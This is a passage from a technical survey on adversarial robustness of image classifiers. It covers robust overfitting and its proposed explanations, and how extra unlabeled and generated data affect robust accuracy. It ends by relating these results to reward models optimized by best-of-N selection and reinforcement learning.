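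Its status is less secure in late 2026 than in 2018, although no published result refutes it. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding the details and have not named the affected systems, so readers cannot tell whether factoring or quadratic residuosity has become easier. Rumours of a factoring breakthrough had spread in the preceding weeks. According to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), the factoring of a 270-digit number in September relied on coordinated computing capacity, not a new algorithm. A large quantum computer could factor such numbers quickly, but nobody has built one.

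If the assumption fails, this task becomes learnable, but the general argument could still hold. It requires only strings that look random to anyone without a secret key, and other hard problems could supply them. Problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are one candidate. In November, Anthropic reported a faster quantum attack on some structured lattice problems. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers noted that the company had found no better attack with ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones.

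## Robust overfitting in adversarial training

Adversarial training of deep networks usually leads to robust overfitting. Robust accuracy on new images peaks partway through training and then falls, even though robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising.

Robust overfitting matters to every view of what robustness costs, because the data, the network and the perturbation set are the same before and after the peak. None of them alone can explain why a network loses accuracy that it had 100 epochs earlier (an epoch is one pass through the training set). A comparison that uses only the final network will also overstate how much data or how large a model robustness requires, or how much standard accuracy it sacrifices.

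Robust overfitting is the fall in robust test accuracy from its peak during training, while the robust generalization gap is the difference between robust accuracy on training images and on new ones. Suppose a network's robust test accuracy peaks at 53%, when its robust training accuracy is 65%, and that by the end of training they are 45% and 95%. The network has overfitted by 8 points, and its gap has grown from 12 points to 50. Stopping at the peak would prevent the overfitting but leave a gap of 12 points.

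### Accuracy lost after the peak

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) tracked robust error during training on four image datasets, using PGD attacks in the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ norms. Most of their networks were small residual networks (ResNet-18), but they used a larger wide residual network for the $\ell_\infty$ runs on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained for 200 epochs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. On SVHN, it started at 0.01. For ImageNet, they continued training robust networks that others had published.

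On CIFAR-10, robust error under the $\ell_\infty$ attack fell to 43.2% shortly after the first learning rate cut, then rose to 51.4%. The table lists each run's lowest robust error and its average over the last five epochs, along with the standard error (on unperturbed inputs) at the same two stages.

| Dataset | Attack | Best robust error | Final robust error | Standard error at best | Final standard error |
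|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| SVHN | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 7.2% | 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 11.3% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 39.9% |
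| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$ | 63.0% | 94.8% | 40.1% | 63.2% |

Under ordinary training, test error usually keeps falling after a network has fitted its whole training set, so people tend to train for as long as they can. Standard error on SVHN and CIFAR-10 also kept falling during adversarial training, but the updates that slightly improved the networks' accuracy on unaltered images reduced it under attack.

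The ImageNet results are the largest but the hardest to interpret. Robust error fluctuated by about 9 points between late epochs in the $\ell_\infty$ run, and standard error rose sharply too, so these networks seem to have deteriorated overall. The table omits the $\ell_2$ radius for ImageNet because Rice and colleagues give conflicting values for it.

Changing the learning-rate schedule did not prevent robust overfitting. With smoother schedules, robust test error changed more smoothly but still eventually rose, and its lowest value was higher than with the original schedule. Robust overfitting also differs from a known failure of single-step training, in which a network learns to resist only the weak attack it trains on. That failure can be detected by running a stronger attack on the training images, whereas robust overfitting appears only on new images.

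### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to keep the network from the epoch with the lowest robust error. Choosing that epoch on the test set would bias the reported error slightly downward, so Rice and colleagues chose it using 1,000 held-out training images. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, almost the same as the lowest robust test error at any epoch, 46.7%.

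The choice of when to stop training largely explains why TRADES seemed to offer a much better tradeoff between robustness and accuracy than plain adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues had reported a robust error of 43.4% for TRADES on CIFAR-10, but their released code stopped after 76 epochs, one epoch after its first cut in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of their own schedule, its robust error rose to 50.6%. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached a robust error of 42.3% under the attack that Zhang and colleagues had used, and its standard error was 13.9%, against 15.1% for TRADES.

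Late training probably also contributed to a gap that Schmidt and colleagues attributed to a shortage of data. Their 47% robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 is close to the final 48.6% in the table and well below the peak of 56.8%.

Other standard remedies for overfitting did no better than early stopping. At the end of training, robust error was 48.8% with cutout, which blanks out a patch of each image, and 49.1% with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights gave 53.0%. Combining these methods with early stopping brought little or no further gain, and the only clear exception was adding unlabeled images.

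Model size does not explain the effect either. As ordinary networks grow, their test error often falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Rice and colleagues found the same pattern in robust error when they widened their networks, but robust overfitting occurred at every width. The robust error of their usual wide network rose from 43.2% at its best to 51.4% at the end of training. A network twice as wide had lower error at both points, but its error still rose from 41.8% to 48.8%.

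### Memorized examples

One explanation is that the network first learns patterns that hold for new images, then lowers its training loss further by memorizing individual images. Networks have enough capacity to do this. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. With TRADES, it reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the training images. Plain adversarial training failed to fit the random labels because its gradients changed too abruptly. It succeeded when training began on unaltered images and shifted gradually to attacked ones, so the earlier failure came from the optimization rather than a lack of capacity.

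In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks memorize training images that have their true labels. They ranked the images by how often the network misclassified them during training. Robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images was close to 100% after adversarial training on all of CIFAR-10, but 0% when those images were left out of training. The easiest images kept much of their robust accuracy when left out. Part of this difference between hard and easy images follows from the ranking, since a network that often misclassifies an image during training is unlikely to classify it correctly without having seen it.

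Their other tests are more informative. Removing the 10,000 hardest images raised robust test accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4%, while removing the 10,000 easiest lowered it to 49.7%. Removing the hardest images also cut standard accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%, so they contain information that helps classify unaltered images. With only the 10,000 hardest images as training data, ordinary training still reached 77.6% standard accuracy, but adversarial training reached only 19.9% standard and 8.7% robust accuracy. These images behave as if they had only the fragile features in the model of Tsipras and colleagues.

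An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) sorted images by their current loss under attack. Robust overfitting persisted when they removed high-loss images shortly before it would have begun, but disappeared when they removed low-loss images, starting at the beginning of training. Most of the harm came from images whose loss became small only after the learning rate cut.

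The two results are partly consistent, because an image that starts out hard and ends with a small loss may be one that the network has memorized. But the network would presumably also have memorized some of the images that had large losses when they were removed, and removing them did not help. The two studies also define "hard" differently. Lee and colleagues measured it by errors on unaltered images over many epochs, while Yu and colleagues used the loss under attack at a single moment.

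Lee and Chung (2026) propose a mechanism in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. For each of four types of network, they trained 60 models on CIFAR-10, using six methods and ten random seeds, and took each model at its peak. They call a training image robustly unlearnable for a type of network if all 60 models failed on it. There were 5,217 such images for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a much larger wide residual network.

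They then prove what such examples can do to a simplified two-layer network. Each input has one patch with a robust feature and several patches of random noise. Most training inputs have a feature that the network can represent, but a few have one that it cannot. Training then goes through two stages:

1. The network learns the feature it can represent. Its loss on most examples becomes small, and they stop influencing the updates.
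2. The few unlearnable examples still have large losses. The network can reduce these only by fitting the noise in those particular examples, which makes its output sensitive to that noise.

An adversary can then add the memorized noise to a new input. The network's robust error approaches at least 50% even on new inputs that contain the feature it has learned. Without the unlearnable examples, this error would approach zero.

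In a controlled test on CIFAR-10, Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable images with unlearnable ones, and robust overfitting grew with the share replaced. The relationship is less clear across network sizes. A large wide residual network has less than a third as many unlearnable images as ResNet-18, yet Yu and colleagues found that robust accuracy fell by similar amounts in both, 8.2 and 7.9 points.

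### Labels that no longer fit

Adversarial training gives every altered image the label of the original. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue that this creates label noise. Suppose a group of similar images all show cats, but only 90% would still count as cats after an attack. Training still labels all of them as cats, so about 10% of the labels are wrong.

They prove a lower bound on this noise. Its leading term is

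$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma}{L},$$

where $q$ is the average true probability of the assigned label, and $L$ and $\sigma$ measure how steeply and how sharply that probability changes near an image. The noise grows with the attack radius and with the ambiguity of the images. If every original label is certain, $q=1$ and the term vanishes. The explanation therefore needs some ambiguous images, and it would not apply to the perfectly separated classes that Yang and colleagues describe.

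Several experiments support this explanation. Dong, Liu and Shang attacked CIFAR-10 images once, at a radius of 16/255, and then trained a new network on the altered images in the ordinary way. The network overfitted even though the images were not attacked again during training. Random noise with a radius of 80/255 caused no overfitting, so altering the images is not enough by itself. Overfitting also faded at small attack radii and when they trained only on images that a group of models classified with high confidence. Memorization could also explain the last result, because those images are also the easy ones.

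Label noise could explain why overfitting does less harm in ordinary training than in adversarial training. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports experiments in which networks fitted training sets with some wrong labels. As the share of wrong labels grew, error under attack rose sharply, while standard test error rose much more slowly. A network can memorize a wrong label by changing its output in a tiny region around one image. New images rarely fall in that region, but an adversary can move nearby images into it.

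Dong, Liu and Shang also trained for far longer than usual, with a fixed learning rate. After about 1,000 epochs, the robust test error of a fairly large network began to fall again. A medium-sized network overfitted without recovering, and a small one improved throughout. Ordinary networks trained on noisy labels show the same three patterns. The overfitting seen over 200 epochs may therefore be the first part of a double descent curve, which qualifies Rice and colleagues' conclusion that double descent and robust overfitting are separate phenomena.

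### Sharp minima and shared features

A third explanation concerns the shape of the loss. At a sharp minimum, a small change to the network's weights raises the training loss steeply, which suggests that the fit depends on details that won't carry over to new images. Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu, Xia and Wang proposed in 2020, therefore perturbs the weights as well as the images. For each update, it shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss, then computes the update at the shifted position.

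Yu and colleagues tested a version that shifts the weights to raise the loss only on images whose loss is already small. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network trained this way ended with 54.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.1 points below its peak. With plain adversarial training, accuracy fell from 52.1% to 46.1%. This shows that the remedy works, but not that sharpness caused the overfitting, because shifting the weights also makes it harder to memorize images.

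A second way of discouraging the fit was to scale up small losses. A ResNet-18 trained this way appeared to keep 56.9% robust accuracy under PGD but had only 26.9% under AutoAttack, so a flat curve under one attack can be misleading.

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) instead examined which features a network uses. A cross-class feature is evidence for more than one class, as wheels are for both cars and trucks. For each class, Wei and colleagues measured how much each feature in the last layer contributed to that class's score on attacked test images, and then compared these contributions between classes. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the contributions became more similar until robust accuracy peaked at epoch 108, but their similarity had fallen considerably by epoch 200.

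Their explanation starts from the usual training label, which puts all the probability on one class. Wheels help distinguish a car from a frog, but they also raise the score for trucks, so a network that relies on them always has some loss. Once the training loss is small, the network can reduce it further by ignoring wheels and relying on features that only cars have. The network then has less evidence to use when an adversary disturbs those features.

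The two changes also coincide on other datasets and networks. This timing is evidence for the account, but it does not show which change causes the other. Wei and colleagues point out that soft labels, which spread some probability over other classes, preserve the shared features and reduce overfitting. The memorization and label-noise accounts also predict that soft labels reduce overfitting.

### An attacker with the wrong objective

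The last explanation, from *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023), is that robust overfitting comes from the loss that the attack maximizes. A defender can safely minimize a smooth loss that is an upper bound on the classification error, because lowering the bound also limits the error. But when an attacker maximizes the same loss, the error doesn't necessarily increase.

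Their example has ten classes. One perturbation leads the network to give the correct class a probability of 11%, one other class 9% and the other eight 10% each. The prediction is still correct, but the cross-entropy loss is $-\ln 0.11\approx2.21$. A second perturbation leads it to give the correct class 49% and one wrong class 51%. The prediction is now wrong, but the loss is only $-\ln0.49\approx0.71$. An attack that maximizes the loss therefore selects the first perturbation and misses the one that causes an error.

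In their method, the attacker and the defender have different objectives. For each wrong class, the attacker looks for the perturbation that most raises that class's score relative to the correct class's, then keeps the most successful one. The defender minimizes the usual loss on the image with that perturbation. With ten classes, the attacker runs nine searches per image instead of one.

On CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained this way fell from a peak of 45.7% to 45.4% at the end of training. With ordinary PGD training, it fell from 46.7% to 39.9%. The new method almost eliminated robust overfitting but did not raise peak accuracy. Its 5.5-point advantage at the end of training shrank to 1.5 points under APGD, a stronger attack.

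Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting happens because the attack maximizes the wrong loss, cross-entropy. But the attack uses this loss from the first epoch, so the choice of loss doesn't explain why accuracy rises for 100 epochs before it falls. Yu and colleagues also removed nearly all of the fall while still using an attack that maximizes cross-entropy. The choice of loss may contribute to robust overfitting, but it is not enough to cause it.

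### Current remedies and the gap that remains

Most current remedies stop the network from becoming too confident about difficult images. Lee and colleagues do this with label smoothing, which moves some of the probability from the correct class to the others. They smooth the labels of harder images more and leave the easiest image's label unchanged. They compared this method with earlier ones on CIFAR-10, using a wide residual network and a strong adaptive attack at radius 8/255.

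| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.2% | 51.8% |
| Labels from the network's own averaged predictions | 85.8% | 52.8% |
| Labels from a teacher network, with weight averaging | 88.3% | 53.5% |
| Smoothing by difficulty | 86.2% | 54.0% |
| Smoothing by difficulty, with weight averaging | 87.1% | 55.9% |

Weight averaging combines the weights from many points late in training. In a separate comparison, smoothing every label equally, with the same average amount of smoothing, gave only 52.0%, so it matters which images receive it. The 51.8% baseline is close to Yu and colleagues' peak for a similar network and well above their final 46.1%, so the improvements in the table are probably in addition to the gain from early stopping.

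Lee and Chung studied training a student network on a teacher network's output probabilities instead of the labels. More robust teachers tended to produce less robust students. The important factor was the teacher's uncertainty on the images that the student could not learn. They measured this uncertainty by entropy, which has a maximum of 2.30 for ten classes. One teacher had an entropy of 0.06 on these images and another had 1.88. The table gives averages over five training methods on CIFAR-10.

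| | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Final standard accuracy | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| Final robust accuracy, PGD | 42.5% | 55.0% |
| Final robust accuracy, AutoAttack | 40.7% | 50.6% |
| Fall from the peak | 7.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Final robust generalization gap | 53.2 points | 28.1 points |

The uncertain teacher almost eliminated robust overfitting, but more than half of the robust generalization gap remained. Only about half of the reduction in the gap came from better performance on new images. The rest came from a drop in robust accuracy on the training images, from about 96% to 83%. Dropout had narrowed the gap in much the same way in Yang and colleagues' experiments. The students still misclassified 45% of new images under PGD, compared with about 17% of training images.

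## Whether more data closes the gap

If robust networks lose accuracy because they train on too few images, their standard and robust accuracy should both rise with more data, and their standard accuracy should eventually match that of ordinary networks. If robustness and accuracy conflict in the data itself, standard accuracy should level off below that of ordinary networks. If network size or training computation is the limit, extra images should soon stop helping a given network, then help again when the network is larger or trains for longer.

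Since 2019, researchers have enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set from 50,000 images to hundreds of millions, first with unlabeled photographs and later with artificial images. Robust accuracy has risen to about 75%, and standard accuracy has also risen.

### Unlabeled inputs in the Gaussian model

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) studies the two-Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, in which robust learning needs many more examples than standard learning. The paper proves that most of those examples can be unlabeled. Robustness requires stable predictions around each input, and a learner can train for stability without labels.

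The method is self-training with the averaging classifier at both stages. Averaging a few labeled examples gives a rough classifier, which predicts labels for many unlabeled inputs. Averaging those inputs, with the predictions (called pseudo-labels) as their labels, gives the second classifier.

The pseudo-labels can be quite inaccurate and still produce a robust classifier. With a million dimensions, $\varepsilon=0.25$ and noise of 40, twice the noise in the earlier example, a classifier built from one labeled example gets 27% of ordinary inputs wrong and fails on practically every attacked one. If it labels 1,000 new inputs, the wrong labels cancel some of the right ones, so the signal in each coordinate falls from 1 to about 0.47. But averaging cuts the noise from 40 to $40/\sqrt{1000}\approx1.3$. The second classifier's margin under attack has a mean of 199,000 and a standard deviation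 of 54,000, so its robust error is below 0.1%.

In the general theorem, let $n_0$ be the number of labeled examples that brings the standard error down to one third. If every example is labeled, $4\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0} \cdot n_0$ examples guarantee a robust error of at most 0.1% in high dimensions. Self-training gives the same guarantee with only $n_0$ labeled examples, but it also uses unlabeled inputs, 72 times as many as the examples in the fully labeled method. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues still applies to the total number of inputs, because removing labels cannot make the problem easier.

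Irrelevant inputs increase the amount of unlabeled data the learner needs. If only a share $\alpha$ of the unlabeled inputs is relevant, the learner needs $1/\alpha$ times as many relevant inputs as it would if all of them were relevant. When half are irrelevant, it needs twice as many relevant inputs and therefore four times as many inputs in total.

### Pseudo-labels for photographs

CIFAR-10 is a labeled part of a much larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. To find suitable images in the rest of that collection, Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize the ten CIFAR-10 classes and an eleventh class for everything else. They picked 50,000 new images per class based on its scores, leaving out any that closely resembled test images. They then used these 500,000 images for robust self-training, the procedure described earlier, with the TRADES loss in the second stage.

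The resulting network had 89.7% standard accuracy and 62.5% robust accuracy under the strongest attack tested, compared with 84.9% and 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images. The first 100,000 extra images gave about half the gain in robustness. Labels mattered much less. A network trained on 8,000 labeled images and the 500,000 unlabeled ones was more robust than one trained on all 50,000 labeled images alone.

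The SVHN dataset of house numbers includes 531,000 extra images with true labels, so researchers could measure how much robust accuracy is lost by training on a model's guesses (pseudo-labels) instead. At a radius of 4/255, adversarial training on the 73,000 core images gave 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding the extra images raised this to 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with true labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result for CIFAR-10, where unlabeled images gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labeled images gave.

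### When more data widens the gap

Extra data can also widen the gap between the robust and standard classifiers' losses on unaltered inputs. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved this in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* for Gaussian clouds whose means are $+\mu_0$ and $-\mu_0$ in every coordinate, with noise $\sigma$. Their loss is the negative margin, $-y(w\cdot x)$, and each weight must lie between $-1$ and $1$.

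Each coordinate can be solved separately. Let $u$ be the average of the label-corrected training inputs in one coordinate. The standard learner sets the weight to the sign of $u$. The robust learner incurs a penalty of $\varepsilon$ per unit of weight, so it sets the weight to the sign of $u$ when $|u|>\varepsilon$ and to zero otherwise. As the sample grows, $u$ approaches $\mu_0$, so the robust learner ends up with the standard weights if $\varepsilon<\mu_0$ and with all weights zero if $\varepsilon>\mu_0$.

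The table shows the gap for $\mu_0=1$ and $\sigma=2$, as a share of the value it approaches when $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\mu_0$.

| Training examples | $\varepsilon=0.5$ | $\varepsilon=0.9$ | $\varepsilon=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| 4 | 6% | 17% | 28% |
| 16 | 11% | 38% | 61% |
| 64 | 2% | 34% | 79% |
| 256 | 0% | 21% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 0% | 5% | 100% |

With one example, neither classifier has learned much, so they hardly differ. The standard classifier then improves faster. Chen and colleagues prove that for $\varepsilon<\mu_0$ the gap grows at least as long as

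$$n<\max\Big\{\tfrac32,\;2\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon/\mu_0}\Big\}\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\mu_0}\Big)^2 ,$$

which is 6 examples for $\varepsilon=0.5$ and 18 for $\varepsilon=0.9$. Eventually it shrinks to zero. For $\varepsilon>\mu_0$ it grows at every sample size.

The permanent gap occurs only if the adversary can cancel the whole difference between the class means, much as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. The temporary gap may not affect accuracy. In the earlier Gaussian example with a million dimensions, noise 20 and $\varepsilon=0.25$, the gap in loss keeps growing until at least 600 examples, even though both classifiers make almost no errors on ordinary inputs with just 100.

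Chen and colleagues also simulated linear regression with one normally distributed feature and noisy labels, and the gap grew with more data even at $\varepsilon=0.05$. This fits the lasting conflict that Javanmard and colleagues found for noisy labels. Widening over some range of sample sizes is therefore weak evidence about the gap's eventual size.

### Millions of generated images

Suitable unlabeled photographs are not always available, so researchers turned to diffusion models, networks trained to turn random noise into realistic images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. They specified the class of each image they generated, so every image came with a label.

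The training runs used the same wide residual network and the same number of updates but different amounts of generated data, always mixed with real images. The table reports robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255, and the best epoch is the one that performed best on held-out images.

| Generated images | Final standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, last epoch |
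|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 87.5% | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 90.6% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 90.9% | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 91.2% | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Robust overfitting lowered the network's robust accuracy by 9 points when it trained without generated images. Adding 500,000 generated images eliminated the overfitting, and early stopping then made no difference. This fits the memorization account, because a network that sees each image only a few times has little chance to memorize it.

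Beyond 500,000 images, the gains were small. Wang, Pang and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity, but training length also mattered. These runs drew only about 15 million generated images in total, so most of the 50 million went unused. With 20 million images and larger batches, training six times as long raised robust accuracy from 63.8% to 67.3%. A larger network with 50 million images reached 70.7% robust accuracy and 93.3% standard accuracy.

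The images also had to be realistic. A million images gave 57.8% robust accuracy when the diffusion model took 5 steps to produce each one, and 63.4% when it took 20.

### A scaling law and its ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict how far this approach could go. They trained wide residual networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using generators of different quality. They then fitted formulas to the test loss. For perfectly realistic images, their main formula is

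$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first term is the loss due to limited size and the second the loss due to limited data. $E$ is the loss that would remain with both unlimited. Lower image quality raises both $B$ and $E$.

With good generators, increasing $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate reduces the loss with the least computation. Given a hundred times more computation, the network should be roughly ten times as large and trained on roughly ten times as many images. By this rule, the record network of Wang, Pang and colleagues was too large for its data. A network less than a third of its size reached 71.6% robust accuracy with the same computation. With more computation, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% standard accuracy.

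Their formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, however large the network and the dataset. Reaching human performance, which they also estimate at about 90%, would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. Their best network used a little over $10^{21}$ operations.

The compute estimate therefore extrapolates by a factor of almost a billion from one family of networks and one training method. The ceiling is also uncertain because it depends on $E$, which no experiment came close to reaching. A better architecture or algorithm could change either number.

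### Attacked images that fool people

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong to find out why robust accuracy might level off below 100%. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified each image. The three people were right on about 64% of them. If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%.

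The attack caused much of the difficulty, since the people's accuracy was 25% lower than on the same images before the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labeled object. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. One attacked photograph of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to them. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

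This weakens the usual assumption that no permitted perturbation changes the true label. It also limits the conclusions that follow from the distances Yang and colleagues measured. Two photographs from different classes may differ by much more than 8/255 in some pixel, even though a smaller, carefully chosen change to one of them makes people assign it to another class.

The agreement between the two 90% estimates is suggestive, but the human estimate is based on three people who knew the project. The attack also targeted the network, so one designed against people might fool them more often.

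### The most robust networks in late 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. According to *VanillaBench*, the leaderboard's newest entries in July 2026 dated from 2024. The most robust entries use MeanSparse, which removes small variations from a trained network's internal features. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reached similar robustness and higher standard accuracy with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

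| Dataset and $\ell_\infty$ radius | Robust network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Vision transformer | 95.8% | 75.0% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | MeanSparse | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Vision transformer | 82.5% | 44.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

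The CIFAR-10 figures are well above 64%, which a chart caption in *VanillaBench* gives as the top of the range. The detailed results in *VanillaBench* list the higher number.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports an ImageNet network more robust than any on the leaderboard. They trained a vision transformer with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned images from the web and reached 71.0% robust accuracy, up from the previous record of 59.6%. To reduce computation, they did most of the training on small versions of the images with single-step attacks, then finished with a short phase of full-size images and three-step attacks. In a test on a smaller network, shrinking the images in the first phase cut its computation by three quarters and lowered both standard and robust accuracy by about 2 points.

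The accuracy loss is smaller when the adversary is weaker. On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, the 20 robust networks in *VanillaBench* average 3.5 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. With an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, the average gap is 7.6 points.

### What the trend can and cannot show

On CIFAR-10, each larger training set has come with higher standard and robust accuracy. Robust accuracy in the first three rows of the table was measured with PGD attacks, and in the other rows with the stronger AutoAttack, so the progress in robustness is, if anything, greater than the table shows.

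| Network | Additional images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES, 2019 | None | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 500,000 unlabeled | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |
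| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 50 million generated | 95.8% | 75.0% |

Most of the standard accuracy that early robust networks lost was therefore avoidable. But standard and robust accuracy can rise together for a long time even if the data contain a conflict between them, because such a conflict limits only the best possible classifiers. The vision transformer is still 3.7 points less accurate on ordinary images than the best ordinary network, and it is unclear from the trend whether that gap will close.

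The table also does not isolate the effect of data, because the networks became larger and trained for longer. Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that computation now limits accuracy more than data does. Using the same 50 million images, they replaced their base transformer with a larger one and trained it five times as long. Standard accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.8% and robust accuracy from 71.3% to 75.0%.

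Generated images complicate the data explanation further. A generator trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images can add nothing beyond what it extracted from them and the assumptions built into its design. Yet its images raised the robust accuracy of a fixed network by 10 points. The original photographs must therefore have held enough information for that improvement, given suitable assumptions. Adversarial training alone had failed to extract it, so this part of the gap came from the training method and not from a shortage of photographs.

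Generated images do add new data when the generator was trained on photographs outside the network's own training set. Wang, Pang and colleagues tested this on TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes, where a network trained without generated images had 21.6% robust accuracy. Adding a million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised this to 23.4%. When the generator was trained on all of ImageNet, the same number of images raised it to 31.3%, and standard accuracy was 65.2% instead of 53.6%.

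## What the results imply for proxies under optimization

Developers often train a language model to write answers that a reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for human judgment, and training pushes the language model toward any answer that the reward model overrates. The results on classifiers suggest that making a reward model robust to this optimization might require more data and reduce its accuracy. But these results don't transfer directly, because an optimizer does more than make small changes to a fixed input.

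### Reward models and two ways to optimize against them

To train a reward model, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $\hat r(x,y)$, and training fits the scores to the comparisons. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer one answer:

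$$\Pr(y\text{ preferred to }y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y'))}} .$$

A lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of 88%.

In best-of-$N$ selection, the language model writes $N$ answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call the model's distribution over answers its policy, $\pi$. Training usually includes a penalty for moving far from the original policy $\pi_0$:

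$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\ln(\pi(y|x)/\pi_0(y|x))$ over answers from the new policy, measured in nats. For best-of-$N$ selection, the standard formula is $\ln N-(N-1)/N$, which is 5.9 nats for $N=1{,}000$.

### From robust error to proxy error

The main terms for classifiers have counterparts for proxies.

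| Classifier under attack | Proxy under optimization |
|---|---|
| Standard error | Average error on answers from the original policy |
| Robust error | Error on the answers that the optimizer can reach |
| Perturbation set | The answers or policies within the optimizer's reach |
| Adversarial training | Training on answers that an optimizer has found |

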